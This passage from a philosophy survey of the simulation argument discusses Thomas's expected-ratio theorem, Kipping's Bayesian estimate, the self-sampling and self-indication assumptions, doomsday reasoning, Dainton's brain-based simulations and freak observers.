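In his example, if I am not simulated, the reference class has a 0.9 probability of containing no simulated people and a 0.1 probability of containing 100 simulated people for every unsimulated one. The expected ratio of simulated to unsimulated people is then 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10, even though there are probably no simulations.

I am nine times as likely to be unsimulated in a world without simulations as to be unsimulated in a world with them. If a world with simulations has 100 simulated people for each unsimulated one, the indifference principle makes me 100 times as likely to be simulated in that world as to be unsimulated in it. The odds that I am simulated are therefore 100 to 10, or 10 to 1.

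| Situation | Relative probability |
|---|---:|
| Unsimulated, in a world without simulations | 9 |
| Unsimulated, in a world with simulations | 1 |
| Simulated, in a world with simulations | 100 |

The odds of being simulated are therefore 100 to 10, or 10 to 1, which gives a credence in SIM of about 0.91. They may be higher, because the example may leave out other ways of being simulated.

Thomas proves that if all I know is that I belong to the reference class, the odds that I am simulated are at least as great as the expected ratio. For each possible ratio r, the probability that I am simulated in a world with that ratio is r times the probability that I am unsimulated in such a world. Adding up the probabilities that I am simulated over every value of r, then dividing by the total probability that I am unsimulated, gives the expected ratio.

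Thomas avoids Birch's objection to Good Evidence because he uses our knowledge of computers only to estimate what would happen if we were unsimulated. In that case our observations are a good guide to reality, so it doesn't matter how little simulated people can learn about the world outside. He also doesn't have to show that anybody will probably run simulations, as long as the chance is not too small compared with the number they might run.

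He still needs an assumption like Impoverished Evidence. Beyond my membership of the reference class, the rest of my evidence must not significantly lower the odds that I am simulated or greatly change the expected ratio. This makes the choice of reference class difficult. A class of people with exactly my evidence leaves out nothing relevant, but if I am unsimulated, it probably contains few or no simulated people, and the expected ratio is low. That doesn't show that I am unsimulated, because the theorem gives only a minimum, but the minimum is too low to be interesting. A broader class may have a high expected ratio, but it may leave out evidence that I am unsimulated.

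Thomas illustrates the problem with the size of the universe. We ordinarily say we know that the universe is over ten billion years old and that vast regions of it have been lifeless for most of that time. Most simulators would probably take the shortcuts Bostrom describes and make the distant parts merely look real. Suppose the expected ratio of simulated to unsimulated people is a million to one among those whose universe *appears* vast and mostly lifeless, but only one of those simulated people in a million lives in a universe that really is so. If the reference class requires a universe that is really vast, the expected ratio falls to 1. If it requires only the appearance, and I know that my universe is really vast, the calculation ignores strong evidence I have against SIM.

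Thomas's simplest answer is that my evidence includes only how the universe appears, so the broader reference class leaves none of my evidence out. He prefers to remain an externalist about evidence and argue that I do not know the universe is vast. If the general appearances strongly suggest that I am simulated, they also suggest that most of the universe I seem to see is not there, and this may prevent me from knowing that it is. Thomas admits he has no compelling argument for this. He also suggests that it might be reasonable to doubt the size of the universe even if my evidence establishes it. The choice of reference class thus raises again the dispute with Weatherson about what counts as evidence, although Thomas's version does not require prior confidence that f_sim is high.

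Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority*, offers a related repair that does not depend on the computing estimates. He argues that nobody should give more than a tiny credence to being an unsimulated person in a world where almost everyone with broadly similar experiences is simulated. If the ratio is 999,999 to 1, someone with credence 0.2 in that ratio can give at most one in five million to being unsimulated in such a world. This limit holds whatever she believes about planet-sized computers, so she need not trust those estimates more than her belief that the stars are real. Like Thomas, Carlsmith has to assume that the rest of her evidence is roughly neutral. His conclusion is also weaker, because she can respect the limit either by raising her credence in SIM or by lowering her credence that f_sim is high. He doesn't know which she should do, though he thinks it would be dogmatic to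 cut her credence in a high f_sim almost to zero just to avoid raising her credence in SIM.

Carlsmith also doubts that Thomas's premise still holds given the indifference principle. He imagines a world where simulations seem nearly impossible and an asteroid is about to wipe out humanity. Expert forecasters, who assume they are unsimulated, estimate a one-in-a-billion chance that humanity will survive and run a billion billion ancestor-simulations. The expected ratio of simulated to unsimulated people is then a billion to one, and Thomas's theorem implies that everyone is almost certainly simulated. Carlsmith thinks it is more reasonable to reject the forecasters' estimate, because they made it without considering the simulation argument.

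Thomas's example shows how much depends on this. Suppose that 0.1 is my overall credence in a world with 100 simulated people for each unsimulated one, rather than my credence given that I am unsimulated. The indifference principle divides this 0.1 into about 0.099 for being simulated and 0.001 for being unsimulated. If I am certain that I am unsimulated in a world without simulations, my credence in SIM is about 0.1 instead of 0.91. The expected ratio, given that I am unsimulated, is now only about 0.11, so the theorem still holds. People usually estimate the chance of future simulations while assuming that they are unsimulated, which favours Thomas's version. But they can revise that estimate once they take SIM seriously without contradicting the theorem.

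## Which observers count, and is the probability about one half?

Thomas starts from how likely future simulations are if we are unsimulated, whereas the astronomer David Kipping starts from the overall probability that anybody ever runs them. In *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument* (2020), Kipping arrives at a credence in SIM of just under one half. He was responding to Elon Musk's remark that there is only a one-in-billions chance that we live in base reality, the world that nobody simulates. Kipping objects that such figures depend on assuming that somebody runs simulations.

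### Kipping's calculation

Kipping merges the first two options of the trilemma into one hypothesis, NONE, which says that nobody ever runs simulations containing conscious beings. Under the alternative, SOME, a civilisation in base reality runs simulations, and people inside some of them run more. The nesting eventually stops because base reality has to supply all the computing power. N is the total number of simulated worlds.

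He gives NONE and SOME a prior probability of one half each. His only evidence is that we are thinking beings who live in some reality or other. This evidence has probability 1 on both hypotheses, so each keeps its probability of one half. If NONE is true, we are certainly in base reality. If SOME is true, base reality is one of N + 1 worlds, and our chance of being in it is 1/(N + 1). Averaging over the two hypotheses gives:

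P(base reality) = 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/(N + 1) = 1/2 + 1/(2(N + 1))

With N = 99, the probability of base reality is 0.505 and the credence in SIM is 0.495. As N grows, the credence in SIM approaches one half without reaching it. Kipping writes in his closing discussion that base reality has a probability below 50%, but by his own equation the probability is above 50%.

### One world or a hundred

Kipping treats our existence as equally likely whether there is one world or a hundred. Philosophers disagree about this step even in much simpler cases. Suppose a fair coin decides how many people wake up in identical rooms: one person if it lands heads, 100 if it lands tails. I wake up in such a room and wonder how the coin landed. Two rules give different answers:

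- **The self-sampling assumption (SSA):** I should reason as if drawn at random from the actual observers in my reference class. If the class is the people in these rooms, all of them see what I see, however the coin landed. Waking up tells me nothing, and my credence in heads stays at 1/2.
- **The self-indication assumption (SIA):** my existence favours hypotheses on which more observers in my situation exist, in proportion to their number. Tails becomes 100 times as likely as heads, and my credence in heads falls to 1/101.

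If we replace the rooms with equally populated worlds, heads corresponds to NONE and tails to SOME with N = 99. SSA then agrees with Kipping, provided the reference class contains only people in our situation. SIA gives a credence in SIM of 99/101, or about 0.98.

| Situation | Kipping | SIA |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unsimulated, and nobody runs simulations | 0.500 | 0.010 |
| Unsimulated, and somebody runs them | 0.005 | 0.010 |
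| Simulated | 0.495 | 0.980 |

Both rules have unwelcome consequences. Bostrom rejects SIA because of a case he calls the presumptuous philosopher, in which two cosmological theories fit the data equally well but one implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. If we could be any of these observers, then under SIA we should be a trillion times as confident in the more populous theory as in its rival, before anybody has done an experiment to decide between them.

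Under SSA, my credence in SIM depends on who belongs to my reference class. Suppose that, if SOME is true, then for each unsimulated person in my situation there are 99 simulated people in it and 900 unsimulated people who are born later and know that simulations exist. If the later people belong to my reference class, only 100 of its 1,000 members are in my situation. If NONE is true and civilisation ends early, all of them are. My evidence then favours NONE by 10 to 1, and my credence in SIM drops from 0.495 to about 0.09. SIA still gives 0.98, because the later people are not in my situation. Kipping says that counting people instead of worlds would hardly change his result, but he assumes that people are spread evenly over the worlds.

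Adlam (2024) argues in *Against Self-Location* that we are never rationally required to adopt any particular credence about which observer we are. She draws on Bertrand's paradox, in which equally natural ways of choosing a "random" chord of a circle give different probabilities for its length. If she is right, neither 0.495 nor 0.98 is the only rational answer, and Bostrom's indifference principle isn't rationally required either.

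### What the even prior implies

Suppose we learned that we live in base reality. Only the first two rows of Kipping's column in the table would remain, and the probability of NONE would be 0.500/0.505. We would have to be about 99% sure that nobody will ever run simulations, although we had learned nothing about computers or about what our descendants will want. The more simulations they would run if they ran any, the surer we would have to be that they will run none. If N were a million, our credence in SOME would be about one in a million.

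This is hard to accept, because people usually assume they are unsimulated when they estimate the chance of future simulations. If they estimate one half, that is the probability of SOME given that they are unsimulated. The expected ratio of simulated to unsimulated people is then 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 99 = 49.5. By Thomas's theorem, the odds of SIM are at least 49.5 to 1, a credence of at least 0.98. This matches the SIA figure because SIA also gives the two unsimulated rows equal weight. Kipping can reply, like Carlsmith, that such estimates may need revising.

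The choice of hypotheses can also be questioned. Bostrom told Scientific American, in *Do We Live in a Simulation?*, that Kipping's appeal to indifference was "rather shaky", because one could equally well give each option of the trilemma a credence of one third. With N = 99, the credence in SIM would then be 0.33. Bostrom's own indifference principle avoids this problem because it does not divide credence among hypotheses.

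Kipping allows that one half may be too high a probability for SOME, since a hypothesis with worlds inside other worlds is more complicated. But if we are in base reality, SOME requires only that somebody eventually runs a certain kind of program, which doesn't make the laws of nature more complicated.

NONE and SOME are also a poor match for the trilemma. Kipping equates SOME with the trilemma's third option, but SOME can be true when most people are unsimulated. Imagine 1,000 civilisations, each with an independent 0.5% chance of running 99 simulations. The chance that none does is below 1%, so SOME is almost certainly true. But on average only five run simulations, which adds 495 simulated worlds to the 1,000 unsimulated ones. If all the worlds have equal populations, f_sim is about one third.

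### "Not yet" and "never"

Kipping repeats his calculation with the added evidence that our world has produced no simulations. If SOME is true, base reality does produce them, so he concludes that we can't be in base reality unless NONE is true. This evidence has probability 1 if NONE is true, and 0.99 if SOME is true and base reality runs 99 simulations that run none of their own. The probability that we are in base reality is then 1/1.99, or about 0.503.

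But we know only that we have not run simulations *yet*. Everyone in base reality before the first simulation knows the same. By Kipping's reasoning, a medieval farmer in base reality could notice that her world contains no simulations and conclude that if anyone ever runs them, she is in one. Kipping defends his timeless way of counting by pointing out, correctly, that time inside a simulation need not match time outside it, but the farmer can't infer from this what her descendants will do. Correcting the mistake changes the probability of base reality only from 0.503 to 0.505, but it restores the possibility that we are the civilisation that will run the first simulations.

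### What would running simulations show?

Kipping told Scientific American that if we ever invented the technology to run such simulations, we would almost certainly be simulated ourselves. The philosopher Peter Lewis suggests the opposite in *The Doomsday Argument and the Simulation Argument* (Lewis 2013). Thomas explains Lewis's point as follows. Most simulated worlds probably contain few simulations or none, so finding many in our world could be strong evidence that we are unsimulated.

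An example based on one of Thomas's shows how both can be right. People in base reality run 100 simulations, people in each of these run 100 more, and the nesting stops there. That makes 1 + 100 + 10,000 = 10,101 worlds, of which only 101 contain simulations. Suppose we discover that ours is one of those 101. The discovery rules out NONE. But if SOME was true all along, it raises the probability that we are in base reality from 1/10,101 to 1/101, because we can no longer be in one of the 10,000 worlds at the bottom.

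The overall effect depends on where we started:

| Probability of base reality | Before the discovery | After it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Kipping's even prior | 50.005% | 1% |
| SIA, or one half given that we are unsimulated | 0.02% | 1% |

After the discovery, someone who follows Kipping and someone who follows SIA agree about what to believe. The follower of Kipping becomes far more confident that she is simulated, because nearly all her credence in base reality depended on NONE. The follower of SIA was already almost certain of SIM, and now considers base reality about 50 times as likely as before.

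The result also depends on whether simulators let simulated people run simulations of their own. Jenkins, whom Thomas quotes, expects them to end each simulation when the people inside become able to do so. If they always did, only base reality would contain simulations, and running one would prove that we live in base reality. Thomas also cites Lyle Crawford's point that finding simulations in our world would hardly make it likely that we live in one of *those*.

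Sean Carroll sees a contradiction in the picture of nested simulations. The argument assumes that people like us could run simulations, but it implies that we probably live at the bottom level, where nobody can. Kipping replies that people at the bottom could still make detailed simulations without conscious inhabitants, and so might reasonably think that simulations with conscious inhabitants were possible. This explains why they would make the assumption, but it would still be false in their world. Thomas avoids the problem by assuming only that we could run simulations if we were unsimulated.

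### The doomsday argument

The doomsday argument also draws a surprising conclusion from a person's place among other observers. Suppose I think it equally likely that 200 billion or 20 trillion people will ever live, and I know that I am among the first 200 billion. If I reason as though I were a random member of the whole human race, the probability of being among the first 200 billion is 1 if the total is 200 billion, but only 1 in 100 if it is 20 trillion. SSA with this reference class therefore makes me about 99% confident that the total is 200 billion, and so that humanity will end early.

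Lewis accepts the simulation argument and rejects the doomsday argument, because he thinks the differences between them matter more than their shared structure. One important difference is that the doomsday argument uses my birth rank to change my beliefs about how many people will live. Bostrom's indifference principle takes the proportion of simulated people as given, so a person can accept it without accepting the doomsday argument. SIA supports both verdicts. It favours SIM, and it leaves the two population figures equally likely, because each implies exactly one person with my birth rank.

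Richmond (2016) takes the opposite view in *Why Doomsday Arguments Are Better Than Simulation Arguments*, arguing that people who sympathise with doomsday reasoning should resist Bostrom's conclusions. The earlier case with 900 later people shows how doomsday reasoning can conflict with the simulation argument. Doomsday reasoning counts against long futures, where most simulations would be run.

### Simulated lives without conscious computers

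All these calculations assume that simulated people are conscious. Bostrom bases this assumption on substrate-independence, but Barry Dainton writes in *Natural evil* that philosophers of mind remain "hopelessly divided" over whether computers could be conscious. His earlier paper *Innocence Lost* (Dainton 2002) argues that the simulation argument does not need conscious computers.

Dainton distinguishes "soft" simulations, which consist of software, from "hard" ones, which work by controlling a living brain. Neural implants or drugs might give a person of the future a completely realistic hallucination of life in 2002, with false memories to match. Her brain would produce the experiences, so even someone who thinks only brains can be conscious has to take this possibility seriously.

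Few people would want to spend a whole life in a simulation, so Dainton counts days of experience instead of lives. Six billion people lived through about 2 × 10^12 days in 2002. If each of the next 10,000 generations contains ten billion people, and each person spends one day in a simulated 2002, they add 10^14 simulated days. Simulated days then outnumber real ones by about 50 to 1, and someone who seems to be living in 2002 has about a one-in-fifty chance of really being there.

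The estimate depends heavily on everybody choosing the same year. If the visits were spread evenly over 2,000 years of history, there would be only about one simulated day in 2002 for every 40 real ones. Dainton suggests that people might favour the early 21st century because they want to experience first becoming aware of the simulation argument. He also considers a much longer future, with a million generations of 100 billion people. Simulated days would then outnumber real ones by about 50 to 1, even if only one person in 1,000 visited 2002.

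Dainton also uses his argument against the doomsday argument. Someone who expects humanity to have a long future should suspect that her experiences really occur later in that future, when most human-type experiences occur. Her position in history is then unremarkable, and it gives her no reason to expect early extinction.

Summers and Arvan (2021), in *Two New Doubts About Simulation Arguments*, think brains may be the only things that could live in a simulation, but they draw a sceptical conclusion. They consider panpsychism, the view that consciousness or something like it is a basic feature of matter, and panqualityism, the view that qualities such as redness pervade the physical world. They also cite evidence that brains work partly by continuous physical changes, such as changes in the electric fields around neurons. A digital computer can represent these changes with numbers without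 undergoing them, just as it can simulate a thermometer without any mercury expanding inside it. If consciousness depends on the physical changes themselves, digital people would have no experiences, or only incoherent ones.

The only way to live in a simulation would then be as a brain in a vat, connected to a computer that supplies its surroundings. Summers and Arvan expect mature civilisations to create few such brains. Their citizens would have better lives than ours, prefer to simulate magic and adventure, and probably have moral objections to imprisoning people in ordinary lives. Bostrom also doubts that there would be many brains in vats. Dainton's day trips avoid some of these objections, since the visitors choose to go and soon return, but this doesn't explain why so many would choose an ordinary day over an adventure.

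Summers and Arvan claim only that we cannot assume substrate-independence, not that either theory of consciousness is true. How much this doubt matters depends again on the choice between SSA and SIA. Suppose that, with N = 99, I have credence one half that digital people would be conscious. Kipping's method then gives a credence in SIM of about 0.25, half the previous figure. With SIA, my credence in SIM falls only from 0.98 to 0.96. As in the presumptuous philosopher case, SIA also raises my credence that computers can be conscious, from 0.5 to 0.98, merely because there would be more people in my situation if they can.

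### Freak observers

Some physical theories imply that, given enough space and time, brains with experiences like ours will occasionally form by chance. Crawford asked in 2013 whether reasoning like Bostrom's would show that we are most likely to be these "freak observers". If they outnumber both ordinary and simulated people with our experiences, an indifference principle that included them would seem to imply that we are probably freak observers. Thomas acknowledges that a version of his argument supports the same conclusion. He sets the problem aside by not counting freak observers as people, which leaves open whether we are more likely to be freak observers than to be simulated.

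Bostrom answers that we should favour theories that imply a larger share of observers see what we see. Most brains that formed by chance would have disordered experiences. Suppose one theory implies that only one observer in a million has experiences as orderly as mine, while another implies that nearly all do. My orderly experience then favours the second theory over the first by about a million to one.

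This answer requires a broad reference class. If I count only observers with exactly my experiences, all of them have orderly experiences on either theory, so the order in mine is no evidence against the first theory. SIA doesn't solve the problem either, because it favours whichever theory implies more observers with my experiences, regardless of how many observers with disordered experiences that theory also implies. Even with a broad class, Bostrom's answer doesn't count against ancestor-simulations, and neither does Schwarz's argument from coherence.
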